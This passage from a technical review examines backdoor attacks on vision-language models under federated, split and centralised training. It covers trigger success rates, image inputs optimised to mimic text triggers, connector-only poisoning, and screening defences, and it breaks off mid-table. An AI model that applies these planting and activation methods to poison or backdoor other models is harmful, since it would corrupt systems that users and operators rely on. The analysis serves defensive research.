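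The larger model did separate the two parts better. It responded less often to the trigger word alone, which makes the backdoor harder to notice. In the earlier invented example, where the trigger word begins 1 question in 1,000, accidental activations would fall from about 1 in 8,200 queries to 1 in 13,800. The results therefore support a narrower conclusion than the one Walmer and colleagues draw: a two-part backdoor is somewhat harder to notice in larger VQA models, but these models aren't noticeably easier to backdoor.

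### How the model combines image and question

Even the better separation seems to depend more on the model's design than on its size. These are the results for seven of the ten designs, again with the smallest detector and optimised patches:

| VQA model | Parameters | ASR with both parts | Text-only rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD, efficient version | 22.8 million | 88.0% | 12.2% |
| MFB | 52.2 million | 89.1% | 14.6% |
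| MCAN, small | 57.3 million | 88.0% | 7.3% |
| MFH | 75.8 million | 88.5% | 13.9% |
| BAN, 8 | 83.9 million | 87.0% | 8.7% |
| MCAN, large | 200.7 million | 87.9% | 7.0% |
| MMNasNet, large | 210.1 million | 88.6% | 7.2% |

MFB and the small MCAN are almost the same size, but the trigger word alone worked twice as often on MFB. Making MCAN three and a half times larger changed this text-only rate by only 0.3 points. MFH is bigger than the small MCAN but had a higher text-only rate with all four detectors and both kinds of patch.

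MFB and MFH multiply question features by image features to produce one combined vector. MCAN uses a stack of attention layers to relate individual words to individual image regions. Those layers may make it easier for the model to learn that the word matters only when the patch is there. They may also explain why MCAN answers ordinary questions more accurately (64.6% for the small version versus 62.9% for MFB). Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

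The comparison between designs is fairly reliable because all ten learned from the same poisoned data for any given detector, although each figure averages only three models. But it doesn't offer much of a defence, since choosing a design with a higher text-only rate would reduce accuracy without lowering the ASR.

### Larger object detectors

The detector seems to matter more. Averaging the published results over the ten VQA designs gives:

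| Detector | Parameters | Plain patches: ASR / text-only rate | Optimised patches: ASR / text-only rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 74.8 million | 76.8% / 21.8% | 88.2% / 10.2% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 136.6 million | 77.3% / 20.2% | 94.9% / 3.6% |
| ResNeXt-152 | 170.1 million | 80.6% / 17.7% | 94.5% / 3.6% |
| ResNeXt-152, modified | 177.1 million | 74.1% / 26.0% | 89.9% / 6.2% |

The attack with plain patches improved with each increase in detector size except the last, while the attack with optimised patches improved only with the first. The fall at the end can hardly be due to size, because the last detector is only 4% larger than the one before. It differs mainly in its training schedule and its use of deformable convolutions, filters that can shift the points they sample. Walmer and colleagues suggest that changes like these may weaken the attack.

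This comparison is much less reliable than the one between VQA designs, because the patches, trigger words and target answers all changed along with the detector. Walmer and colleagues made ten optimised patches per detector and kept the best three. ASR varied by 9 to 23 points among the ten patches for a single detector, whereas the four averages in the table differ by less than 7.

The smallest detector has the lowest ASR here, at 88.2%, but an attacker who keeps looking for a better patch could easily erase this difference. The purple-flowers patch from the earlier experiments targeted the same detector and reached 98.3% on the smallest VQA model.

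### Two image encoders for CLIP

Zhang and colleagues ran their shared-trigger attack on federated prompts with two versions of CLIP's image encoder. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, builds up its description of a picture from small neighbourhoods of pixels. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, cuts the picture into squares and relates them to one another through attention. The table gives the ASR for ResNet-50 and how many points higher or lower it was for ViT-B/16.

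| Dataset | Even data: ResNet-50 | ViT, difference | Uneven data: ResNet-50 | ViT, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 89.5% | +2.7 | 90.5% | +1.7 |
| Aircraft | 87.4% | −1.9 | 96.0% | −0.9 |
| Stanford Cars | 91.5% | −8.1 | 66.6% | +20.1 |
| Pets | 63.0% | +0.2 | 31.9% | +36.3 |
| Flowers | 81.3% | +2.2 | 98.6% | −3.1 |
| EuroSAT | 93.1% | +4.4 | 93.2% | +6.3 |
| UCF101 | 93.1% | −2.8 | 92.7% | +2.7 |
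| DTD | 83.0% | −15.7 | 82.3% | −10.8 |

Neither ViT nor ResNet-50 is consistently safer. ViT had the higher ASR on four of the eight datasets with even data and on five with uneven data. On Stanford Cars, Flowers and UCF101, the order reversed when the data distribution changed. With uneven data, ViT's average ASR was 6.5 points higher than ResNet-50's, but this gap came entirely from Stanford Cars and Pets. On the other six datasets, ResNet-50's average was marginally higher.

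The tables give one figure per setting and don't show how much results vary across repeated runs, so most of the small differences could be due to chance. The clearest pattern is on DTD, where ResNet-50 had the higher ASR both times by more than ten points. Even there, the trigger noise may fool ResNet-50 more easily whether or not the prompt is poisoned.

The clean accuracies for uneven data can't show which encoder hides the attack better, because several of the no-attack figures look like copying errors. For ViT on both Flowers and Pets, for example, the accuracy after tuning without an attack is identical to the accuracy before any tuning.

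### More training examples

The number of labelled examples is a training setting rather than part of the architecture, but the operator usually chooses both at the same time. Khan and colleagues tested 2, 4, 8 and 16 examples per class and found that ASR rose with the number of examples, which they attribute to stronger memorisation of the poisoned images. Clean accuracy also rose.

They describe the increase as clearest on Aircraft and Food101. On Aircraft, however, the ASR was already so high with eight examples that the last doubling can't have added much. The ASR rose far more on Food101, but it also varied widely there when the number of examples stayed the same.

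Doubling the examples gives the malicious clients more pictures to poison and, with a fixed number of passes over the data, also doubles the training steps, so either change could be the cause. Khan and colleagues tested only the ViT-B/16 encoder, and other encoders may behave differently.

Limiting the number of examples wouldn't be a dependable precaution. The attack by Zhang and colleagues worked well with just six per class, and fewer examples would also make the model less accurate.

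### Moving the cut in split training

In split training, the position of the cut determines how much of the model each party controls. The evidence on its effect comes from image-only models and mostly concerns malicious servers.

The server attacks described earlier suggest that a malicious server's attack is harder when the client holds more layers. The trigger may be lost at any layer held by an honest client, which is consistent with Tajalli and colleagues' attack working better when the client held very few. A deeper client is presumably also harder to imitate, though Xi and colleagues varied only the depth of the imitation, not that of the client.

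None of these results establishes a safe depth at which to cut the model, and a deeper cut makes the client do more of the computation that split training is meant to spare it. In Syfullah and Khalil's medical VQA system, the client holds only about 17% of the parameters. These results suggest that such a split favours a malicious server, though nobody seems to have tested it.

The effect should be the opposite for a malicious client, because the more layers it holds, the fewer layers the honest server runs between the client's activations and the answer. An operator who deepens the cut to guard against the server therefore gives each client more control, and the other parties have to trust the clients more.

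### Planting through text and activating through images

Chat assistants such as LLaVA convert a picture into a sequence of vectors like those that represent words. An image encoder extracts features, and a small network called a connector translates them into the language model's embedding space. The language model then joins the picture and text vectors into one sequence and applies self-attention to all of it, without separating the two kinds.

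Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Skin*, used this shared space to activate a text backdoor with a picture. They fine-tuned 13 vision-language models on poisoned text alone, so that a trigger in the prompt caused behaviour such as refusing the request. The image encoder didn't change. They then altered a picture until one of its vectors resembled the embedding of the trigger word. With E for the image encoder and connector together, x for the picture, δ for the alteration and h for the trigger word's embedding, the aim is

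$$E(x+\delta)_i\approx h\quad\text{for some position } i$$

The language model then receives something close to the trigger word even though the user never typed it. The attacker must have the model's weights and know the original trigger, but doesn't need to poison any pictures or change the model again.

Their main measure compares the altered picture with the original trigger. If $a_0$ is the ASR without a trigger, $a_T$ the ASR with the text trigger and $a_I$ the ASR with the altered picture, the score when the picture raises the ASR is

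$$R=\frac{a_I-a_0}{a_T-a_0}$$

If the text trigger raises the rate from 10% to 60% and the picture raises it to 35%, the score is 0.5. Most scores were above zero, and several were above 1, meaning the picture worked better than the text. But a high score doesn't imply a high ASR. If the text trigger adds two points and the picture adds six, the score is 3. The paper's headline improvement of up to 330% is also relative, so it may partly reflect a weak original backdoor.

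Wang and colleagues ran a more practical test on real photographs. They took eight backdoored models and tried to alter 100 photographs for each, with at most 500 optimisation steps per photograph. They succeeded on all 100 for one model, 83 for another, 48 for a third, four for each of two more, and none for the remaining three. The attack is therefore possible but far from reliable. The eight models had different triggers and target behaviours, so the results don't show which architecture is safest.

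Optimised pictures can also make a clean model, one without a backdoor, produce unwanted output. As with the noise attacks on CLIP, the backdoor may therefore not be the cause. This is less of a concern here because the pictures are optimised to match the embedding of a word, not to produce the unwanted output. A clean model should respond as if the prompt contained one more harmless word. Running the same pictures through a copy of the model without the backdoor would test this.

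Some vision-language models process images and text separately and give the language model access to image features through dedicated cross-attention layers. Wang and colleagues argue that this separation makes their attack harder, and preliminary results on a Llama 3 vision model suggest the same. They also warn that the separation may reduce performance and that attackers could target the cross-attention layers themselves. There is a clearer reason to expect this design to help than any other discussed here, but preliminary results aren't enough to justify relying on it.

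### Poisoning only the connector

An attacker may not need to modify the language model. In *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the connector. In LLaVA-1.5, the connector has about 21 million parameters, while the language model has 7 or 13 billion.

The attack used one example of a single input type, such as an image, together with 49 variations on it. Through training on these and clean data, the connector learned to link a small region of the shared embedding space to the attacker's chosen answer. The attacker records the centre of that region. Later, the attacker can take an input of another type, such as a sound recording, and alter it slightly until its embedding moves close to the centre. The altered input produces the chosen answer when submitted with a matching prompt.

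The ASR reached 99.9% on PandaGPT and NExT-GPT when the activating input was of the same type as the poisoned examples, and was above 95% in most tests when it was of a different type. No clean input activated the backdoor, and performance on ordinary tasks fell by at most 1.4%. The attacker must optimise each activating input, but can do so on public copies of the encoder and language model without access to the deployed system.

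These rates are much higher than those for the photographs in *Under the Skin*. One likely reason is that an attacker who trains the connector can create a target that other inputs can reach, whereas the altered photographs had to imitate the embedding of an existing word.

### When different parties train different modules

Both studies trained their models centrally, so applying their results to federated or split training takes some inference. The connector study is closest to split training, because its attacker supplies one module to a victim who gets a clean encoder and language model elsewhere and keeps both frozen. A split run in which one party trains the connector would be vulnerable to the same attack, even if the other parties' modules were clean. If several clients trained copies of the connector and a server averaged them, honest clients' updates would dilute the poison, as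 they do in other federated attacks.

The type of data a party holds also does not reliably indicate which backdoors it can plant. A participant with only text could help fine-tune the language model and leave a backdoor that somebody else later activates with an image. Inspecting the training images would not reveal the backdoor, because none of them contained a trigger. A backdoor activated by an image did not necessarily come from whoever trained the image encoder. Blocking the type of input that the attacker poisoned might not help either, if the finished model accepts another type that reaches the same part of the embedding space.

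The finding may also make two-part triggers harder to measure. If a picture can reproduce the embedding of a trigger word, one altered picture might supply both parts. The backdoor might then work without anything in the text, even if the image-only rate is near zero. Neither study tested this.

None of this applies directly to CLIP used as a classifier. CLIP doesn't put image features and words into one sequence, and the user of a federated prompt normally supplies only an image, so there is no text trigger for the image to imitate.

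## Comparing with centralised training

Organisations that could pool their data if they had to would want to know whether keeping the data separate makes a backdoor more or less likely. Published attack success rates (ASRs) for centralised and shared training can't be compared directly, because the studies use different models, triggers and amounts of poisoned data. But simple mathematics shows what to expect when the poisoned data are the same.

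In split training with one client, the client uses the server's gradient for the activations z to update its own weights $\theta_c$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_c}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta_c}$$

In split training, the client's layers receive the same gradient that they would get inside an undivided model. If everyone follows the protocol, the split model therefore learns the same things as an undivided one, including any backdoor in the data.

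Federated averaging has a similar property. Suppose K clients with equal amounts of data each take one gradient step of size η on all their data, starting from the same weights $w_t$. The average of their results is

$$\frac1K\sum_{k}\big(w_t-\eta\nabla L_k(w_t)\big)=w_t-\eta\,\nabla\Big(\frac1K\sum_k L_k\Big)(w_t)$$

The right-hand side is one step of centralised training on all the clients' data combined, so averaging dilutes poisoned examples no more than pooling the data would. Real runs differ because clients take many steps between averages, often with more complicated optimisers than plain gradient descent. A malicious client can also go beyond poisoning its data, for example by scaling its update. If one form of training resists the same poisoned data better than another, a difference of this kind should explain it.

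### The one direct comparison

Sun and Ochiai's BiCSL seems to be the only split vision-language model that anyone has attacked alongside a centralised one. Each client has a visual question answering (VQA) model without its output layer, which turns a picture and a question into a single vector, and an answer projection network, which uses pre-trained word embeddings to turn the text of the answer into another vector. Two small adapter networks on the server map these vectors into a shared space.

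Write $u_i$ for the adapted vector of question i and its picture, $a_i$ for the adapted vector of its answer, and B for the batch size. The training loss is

$$\mathcal L=-\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot a_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(u_i\cdot a_j/\tau)}$$

Training moves each question's vector towards the vector of its own answer and away from those of the other answers in the batch, much as CLIP matches pictures with captions. The trained model returns the answer whose vector is most similar to the question's.

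The client sends the outputs of both modules to the server together, and the server returns a gradient for each, so the client can update both at the same time. In an ordinary U-shaped split, the data must pass through the parts in sequence. BiCSL also averages weights across clients. The main server averages the adapters, while a second server averages the client modules so that the main server never receives them. Sun and Ochiai argue that hiding the complete model this way makes it harder for an attacker to design a backdoor.

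Sun and Ochiai tested BiCSL with a two-part attack that altered the picture and put a malicious token in the question. BiCSL held up better than both centralised training and ordinary split training. In the version published in March 2024, they call its resilience "significantly enhanced".

### What could explain the result

Cutting the model can't be the reason, given the chain rule above. BiCSL also changes the loss, which has a large effect on what the model learns. The attack experiment used the small version of the VQA model MCAN. With centralised training, this model answers 67.2% of questions correctly using the usual cross-entropy loss and 53.2% using the contrastive loss. With BiCSL, it answers 48.4% correctly. Changing the loss seems to reduce accuracy about three times as much as dividing the training between two clients, though the comparison is approximate because the 67.2% figure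 comes from a separate set-up. A model that learns ordinary answers less well may also learn the attacker's answers less well.

Sun and Ochiai had already trained centralised models with the contrastive loss for their accuracy comparison. Attacking one of these models would have shown how much of the resistance comes from the loss.

The attack was also untargeted, so any wrong answer counted as a success. This makes it hard to compare models with different clean accuracies. Suppose one model answers 67% of clean questions correctly and another 48%, and the trigger brings both down to 40%. The second looks more robust because it lost only 8 points rather than 27, even though both perform equally badly under attack. A targeted attack with a rare answer, like the "wallet" backdoor of Walmer and colleagues, avoids this problem.

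The experiment also did not measure the attack's success rates with only the trigger's text or only its image. If the word alone caused most of the successes, as often happens without counterexamples, the experiment provides little evidence about two-part triggers.

The attacker's lack of knowledge is the most doubtful part of the claimed advantage. A malicious client in BiCSL has the whole VQA model except its output layer, and lacks only two shallow adapters. It could train substitutes for them, just as the malicious server of Xi and colleagues trained a substitute for the client's layers. Many training runs will also start from a public model. Operators shouldn't rely on secrecy, though it may slow an attacker down.

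All of this is based on one of the seven models in the accuracy comparison. BiCSL may still have a real advantage, but the experiment provides little evidence that split training causes it.

### The cost in accuracy

Sun and Ochiai also report that BiCSL is not significantly less accurate than centralised training with the same loss. Their own figures contradict this:

| VQA model | Centralised, contrastive loss | BiCSL, two clients | Gap |
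|---|---|---|---|
| BAN | 36.23% | 35.11% | 1.12 |
| BUTD | 45.08% | 40.96% | 4.12 |
| MFB | 46.98% | 42.43% | 4.55 |
| MCAN, small | 53.18% | 48.42% | 4.76 |
| MCAN, large | 53.32% | 48.44% | 4.88 |
| MMNas, small | 51.54% | 45.14% | 6.40 |
| MMNas, large | 53.82% | 49.89% | 3.93 |

They describe their test as a paired t-test and report t = 1.357. A paired test looks only at the gaps. These have a mean of 4.25 points and a standard deviation of 1.60, so

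$$t=\frac{4.25}{1.60/\sqrt7}=\frac{4.25}{0.603}\approx 7.05$$

With seven pairs, any value above 2.447 is significant at the 5% level. The loss of accuracy is therefore clearly significant.

The published value comes from the formula for unpaired samples. The variance between models is 41.2 for centralised training and 27.5 for BiCSL, which gives

$$t=\frac{4.25}{\sqrt{(41.2+27.5)/7}}=\frac{4.25}{3.13}\approx 1.36$$

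That formula treats the large differences between BAN and the better models as noise, even though BAN is weak under both forms of training. The paired test removes those differences by comparing each model's results under the two forms of training.

The two MCANs and the two MMNas models may not be independent. Averaging each pair leaves five gaps with a mean of 3.96 points and a t-statistic of about 5.4, still well above the critical value of 2.776.

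The loss in accuracy also varies by question type. Averaged over the seven models, it is 9.7 points on counting questions, 5.7 on yes-or-no questions and 1.5 on the rest. The overall figure would understate the loss for an application that depends on counting, such as one that counts lesions in a scan.

### Accuracy in a newer system

More recently, Syfullah and Khalil trained two VQA models in three ways: centrally, with federated averaging, and with their U-shaped split. One model is based on BiomedCLIP, and the other is a small custom model with about 8.5 million parameters. The federated and split runs used five clients.

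| Dataset | BiomedCLIP: centralised | Federated | Split | Custom: centralised | Federated | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 43.7% | 44.6% | 37.9% | 39.3% | 36.4% | 43.9% |
| SLAKE (medical) | 81.2% | 83.5% | 74.2% | 78.2% | 65.9% | 67.8% |
| PathVQA (pathology) | 68.4% | 69.2% | 58.3% | 46.9% | 46.6% | 48.3% |
| VizWiz (photographs by blind people) | 60.9% | 62.6% | 61.0% | 62.3% | 60.0% | 62.8% |

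The effect of splitting a VQA model varies with the model and the dataset. With BiomedCLIP, split training scored 6 to 10 points lower than centralised training on the three medical datasets and no lower on VizWiz. With the custom model, it scored 10 points lower on SLAKE but slightly higher on the other three datasets.

Since an exact split computes the same gradients as centralised training, gaps of this size must have other causes. The split runs made 20 passes over the data, while the centralised runs made up to 30 and the federated runs made 60. The extra passes may be why federated BiomedCLIP beat the centralised version on every dataset. The split runs also kept the client's encoders frozen for the first four rounds and gave some clients' data less weight than others'. Chance matters too, at least on VQA-RAD, which has only 451 test questions.

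### The same poisoned share in split and federated training

Syfullah and Khalil's split VQA model, like BiCSL, has been tested with a backdoor. They ran the attack on the custom model with SLAKE. Each malicious client added an image-only trigger, a white square, to 20% of its pictures, with one fixed answer as the target, and flipped 30% of its labels. The table gives the ASR without a defence and the pooled poisoning rate, which is the share of all the clients' examples that contain the trigger.

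| Malicious clients out of five | Pooled poisoning rate | ASR, split | ASR, federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 4% | 44.1% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 8% | 95.3% | 93.0% |
| 3 | 12% | 96.3% | 97.0% |

With one malicious client, the backdoor was eleven times as successful in split training as in federated training, probably because the two methods update the model differently. In split training, the server adjusts its layers after every batch, so the malicious client's batches affect them at full strength. In federated training, each client makes three passes over its own data before the server averages the results, and the four honest models then outweigh the malicious one. With two malicious clients, federated training gave almost no protection.

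Syfullah and Khalil don't report the ASR for centralised training on the same poisoned data. It would probably be closer to the split figure than to the federated one, because both centralised and split training apply every batch directly. Training on a single pool with 4% of the data poisoned would test this with little extra work.

### Federated prompts and a centralised attack

The usual centralised reference for attacks on CLIP prompts is BadCLIP, which optimises a noise trigger while training the prompt. Khan and colleagues based their federated attack on it. They report an attack success rate of nearly 100% for BadCLIP and 16.3% to 93.9% for their own attack. They attribute the gap to the server averaging poisoned updates with honest ones, which dilutes the poisoned updates.

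Dilution probably accounts for some of the gap, but the comparison changes too many things at once to show how much. The federated paper notes that BadCLIP poisons a large portion of the training data. BadCLIP also learns one trigger, while each malicious client in the federated attack learns its own. The shared trigger of Zhang and colleagues had an ASR above 90% on several datasets, so a federated attack can come close to the centralised result despite averaging.

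A fairer baseline would train centrally on the malicious clients' altered pictures, with their several triggers, pooled with everyone else's pictures. If the ASR stayed low, the cause would be the separate triggers or the low poisoning rate. If it rose to nearly 100%, averaging would better explain the low ASR in federated training.

### How little poison a central pool needs

Centralised attacks on CLIP's original training use far lower poisoning rates than the federated attacks on its prompts. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, attacked CLIP models trained on 3 million and 15 million captioned pictures, and none of the poisoned models had significantly lower clean accuracy. *CleanCLIP* (2023) uses 1,500 poisoned pictures in a set of 3 million (0.05%). *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023), which proposes a defence for CLIP's pre-training, assumes a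 backdoor attacker can poison at most 0.15% of the data.

In a federated run of the same size, a quarter of the clients could reach a pooled rate of 0.05% by altering only one in 500 of their examples, which would be very hard to find by inspecting samples of their data. A low rate can still expose a model to many poisoned pictures. In *CleanCLIP*, the model sees them 96,000 times over 64 passes of training. A federated prompt trained on eight pictures per class has far fewer chances to learn, so the rates from one setting don't carry over to the other.

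Larger vision-language models that generate text can also learn a backdoor from a small amount of poisoned data. *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift* (Liang, Liang et al., 2024) reports an ASR of up to 97% after poisoning 0.2% of 350,000 training examples, or about 700. The poisoning rate needed depends heavily on the trigger. In a separate test with 0.5% of the data poisoned, the ASR was 4.8% for an ordinary six-character text trigger, 54.4% for a twelve-character one, and more than 99% for an optimised string of six unusual characters.

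Most centralised experiments draw the attacker's examples and the test examples from similar data. In a federated run, the two may differ, for example because the malicious client is a hospital with a different scanner. Liang and colleagues imitated such a difference by restyling the training pictures and testing on ordinary photographs. With 5% of the data poisoned, a simple patch that had worked well on unaltered data had an ASR of 7.7% after training on expressionist pictures and 14.3% after training on pictures in a style they call realism. The ASR of a pattern blended into the whole picture stayed above 98% with both styles. The two-part trigger of Walmer and colleagues had an ASR of 97.4% with the expressionist style and 39.9% with realism.

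A weak result in a federated run with uneven data could therefore come from the mismatch between clients rather than averaging. The patch recovered when at least a tenth of the training pictures were in their original style, so the mismatch may matter less when honest clients' pictures resemble the test data.

### Poison spread across honest clients

Federated training comes closest to a central pool when every client has the same share of poisoned data. The text-only experiments of Zhao, Hu and Liu, in which honest clients unknowingly collected poisoned examples, show how much the spread matters. Zhao and colleagues describe an affected client's update as a mixture:

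$$\Delta_k\approx(1-\lambda)\,\Delta_k^{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\Delta_k^{\text{bd}}+\varepsilon_k$$

Here λ is the strength of the backdoor's contribution and ε is noise. If a share ρ of the clients is affected, the average contains the backdoor with strength ρλ. If λ were proportional to the poisoned fraction of a client's data, ρλ would depend only on the pooled poisoning rate, not on how the poisoned data was spread across clients.

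But the earlier figures show that the distribution of poisoned data across clients did matter. Poisoning 2% of every client's data worked at least 70 times as often as poisoning 10% at one client in ten, although it poisoned only twice as much of the pooled data. A single client's λ therefore seems to level off as its share of poisoned data rises.

Zhao and colleagues track the backdoor during training by comparing the size of the global update in the "backdoor direction" with its size in all other directions. They estimate that direction from the difference between the average updates of affected and clean clients. The ratio rises quickly, peaks, and then falls, because a client whose model has already learned the backdoor has little left to change. The peak comes earlier when more clients are affected. But the measure needs clean clients for comparison, so it can't be used when every client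 is affected, which is the case most like centralised training.

One advantage of federated training over pooled data is that contributions arrive separately, so the server can reject a suspicious one. Two of the defences that Zhao and colleagues tested kept the attack success rate near zero while fewer than half of the clients were affected, but none of the defences worked once most clients were affected. If all the clients download the same poisoned public dataset, the operator could lose this advantage even though no client is malicious.

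### When more clean data makes a backdoor stronger

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which more clean data strengthens a backdoor. The usual argument about dilution assumes that more clean data weakens a backdoor, or at least does not strengthen it.

Their main experiment used Qwen3-8B, a text-only language model. They told one copy of the model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A second copy, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. When they added to the training data 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the trained copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

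Longer training doesn't explain this, because training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still gave 0%. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the rate was highest, at 58.7%, when 30% of the data was poisoned, and zero when all of it was.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean data works by contrast. In the poisoned data, "Michael" always appears together with a request for numbers, so the model can't tell which of the two goes with German. Clean requests for numbers without "Michael" settle the question. They illustrate this with a simple regression model, in which the strength of the backdoor is

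$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

Here, $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data of exactly the same kind. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to changing its response to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 clean examples with q = 1 raises L to 0.76. If q = 0, L stays at 0.03 however many clean examples are added.

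The other experiments mostly fit this account. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions reduced the German rate to zero, and so did removing the names. About 500 poisoned examples were enough when there were 100,000 clean ones.

The experiment closest to an ordinary backdoor used a small classifier of handwritten digits. Its training data included 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner, all labelled 7. The patch made the model classify other images of 0 to 4 as 7 almost every time, with or without extra clean data. But the clean data helped the backdoor work on the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, which had never carried the patch in training. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 raised the success rate on those digits from 9.8% to 60.5%.

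It is unknown whether honest clients in a federated run could strengthen a backdoor in the same way, because all these experiments were centralised and none trained a model on pictures and text together. It is plausible, because honest clients have data for the same task without the trigger, which provides the contrast. If each client took a single plain gradient step per round, the run would be equivalent to training on the mixed pool. But clients usually take many steps, and the choice of optimiser also matters. In a version of the German experiment with another small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, the backdoor appeared with AdamW but not with plain gradient descent.

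Checking a client's data by training a test model on that data alone could miss a backdoor that would appear once other clients' data was added. Mixing the suspect data with clean examples of the same task before training the test model would be safer.

### A fair comparison

A fair experiment would start from one set of altered examples and use it in every form of training. If client k has $n_k$ examples and alters a fraction $q_k$ of them, the pooled poisoning rate is

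$$r=\frac{\sum_k n_k q_k}{\sum_k n_k}$$

Suppose 20 clients hold 1,000 examples each, and five of them (25%) are malicious and each alter half of their data. Together they alter 2,500 of the 20,000 examples, a pooled rate of 12.5%. The centralised run should use the same 20,000 examples, including those 2,500. Poisoning 25% or 50% of the central pool would give the centralised attacker two or four times as many altered examples.

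At a poisoning rate of 12.5%, a good trigger may succeed almost every time in every form of training, which would hide any difference between the forms. Syfullah and Khalil found this at 8%. The experiment should therefore also use much lower rates. It should include a run in which 12.5% of the data at each of the 20 clients is poisoned, since concentrating the same amount of poison at a few clients can change the result.

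The trigger should also be the same in every run. The simplest way is to optimise it once on the public model and then leave it unchanged. If an attacker adapts the trigger during one run but not another, the effect of adapting it will look like a weakness in the form of training.

Training steps are harder to match. If each of the 20 clients makes one pass over its data per round, in batches of 50, for 50 rounds, each takes 1,000 steps and together they take 20,000. A centralised run with batches of 50 also takes 20,000 steps, but one after another, so its weights can move much further. With batches of 1,000, it takes 1,000 steps. Both centralised runs make 50 passes over the data, and it is worth doing both. If their ASRs differ, ASR depends on the number of consecutive steps and not just on where the data is.

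For a method such as BiCSL, which changes several things at once, the experiment should change them one at a time:

| Run | Loss | Attacker knows the full model | Effect measured against the previous run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | Cross-entropy | Yes | Starting point |
| Centralised | Contrastive | Yes | The loss |
| Split, all data at one client | Contrastive | Yes | The cut, which should have no effect |
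| Split, data divided between clients | Contrastive | Yes | Dividing the data and averaging the weights |
| Split, data divided between clients | Contrastive | No | Keeping the model secret |

If the trigger comes from a public model and never changes, secrecy can't affect the result, so the attacker in the last two runs must design the trigger using whatever knowledge it has.

For every run, researchers should report clean accuracy and the attack success rate with the full trigger, with only its text part, and with only its image part. They should report the same rates for a model trained without an attack. They also need to use several models and random seeds, and test the differences in pairs.

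Using the same poisoned data in each form of training shows only whether the form changes what a model learns from that data. A second set of runs should let each attacker do everything its role allows. A federated client could scale its update and adapt its trigger to each new global model, and a split client could alter its activations, while someone who contributes data to a central pool could do none of these. Federated or split training might resist poisoned data better than centralised training and still be riskier once attackers use these abilities.

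## Screening contributions during training

A server that never sees the clients' data can still inspect what each client sends before using it. The server doesn't know the trigger and usually has no suitable test data, so most screening methods look for contributions that differ from the rest. This works well when malicious contributions are few and unusual, but less well when honest clients also differ a lot from one another, as hospitals with different patients do.

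### Aggregation rules that limit a malicious client

In plain federated averaging, a single extreme update can move the result as far as the attacker likes. Several alternatives limit that influence:

- The median takes the middle value of each parameter instead of the average.
- The trimmed mean drops the m highest and m lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest, where m is the expected number of malicious clients.
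- Norm bounding shrinks any update larger than a set limit, such as the median size.
- Multi-Krum adds up each update's distances to its nearest neighbours and averages only the updates with the smallest totals.
- FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another, on the theory that attackers with a common goal send similar updates.
- Added noise blurs the updates so that no single client has a precise effect. The same technique, known as differential privacy, also protects the clients' data.
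- FLAME groups similar updates, drops those outside the main group, limits the size of the rest and adds noise.

Suppose six honest clients change a parameter by −0.1, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and two malicious clients change it by 0.8. The average is 0.225, compared with 0.033 for the honest clients alone. The median and the trimmed mean with m = 2 are both 0.1. If the attackers sent 8 instead of 0.8, the average would rise to 2.025, but the median and trimmed mean would stay at 0.1.

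The attackers still have some influence, because the median of the honest values alone is 0.05. They can shift the median by the same small amount in every round. They can also choose values inside the honest range, which is wider when clients have different data.

### Results against separate noise triggers

Khan and colleagues tested four of these rules and their own detector against their attack on federated CLIP prompts. In this attack, each malicious client has its own noise trigger. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR).

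| Defence | Flowers | Pets | DTD | Aircraft | Food101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7% | 16.3% | 34.8% | 93.9% | 20.6% |
| Norm bounding | 22.0% | 22.5% | 37.5% | 86.2% | 17.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 12.3% | 5.6% | 31.0% | 83.1% | 6.4% |
| Median | 10.4% | 5.3% | 28.1% | 79.4% | 5.5% |
| FLAME | 3.8% | 7.8% | 8.7% | 16.4% | 3.2% |
| SABRE-FL, their detector | 1.1% | 4.4% | 6.8% | 7.6% | 1.9% |

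Clean accuracy stayed within about two points of the undefended model in every case. Norm bounding did little, probably because these attackers tune their prompts normally and don't need to send oversized updates. The median and trimmed mean worked well on three datasets but left most of the attack intact on Aircraft, where it was strongest.

FLAME came fairly close to the detector, with an average ASR of 8.0% compared with 4.4%. On some datasets, the undefended ASR varied between repeated experiments by more than this 3.6-point gap, so the ranking isn't certain. The difference matters because FLAME needs only the prompt updates, whereas the detector needs information about the clients' images.

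Without the attack success rate of an honestly trained model, readers cannot tell whether a rate such as 4.4% on Pets means that some of the backdoor survived.

### When a defence also stops the learning

Zhang and colleagues tested defences against their stronger attack, in which all the malicious clients share one trigger. The clients had uneven data. The defences included the rules above and Multi Metric, which checks for updates with an unusual size or direction. The table shows clean accuracy followed by ASR for two of their five datasets.

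| Defence | EuroSAT, ResNet-50 | EuroSAT, ViT | DTD, ResNet-50 | DTD, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned CLIP, no attack | 37.5% / – | 47.5% / – | 40.4% / – | 43.1% / – |
| Plain averaging | 76.3% / 93.2% | 75.2% / 99.5% | 61.1% / 82.3% | 65.4% / 71.5% |
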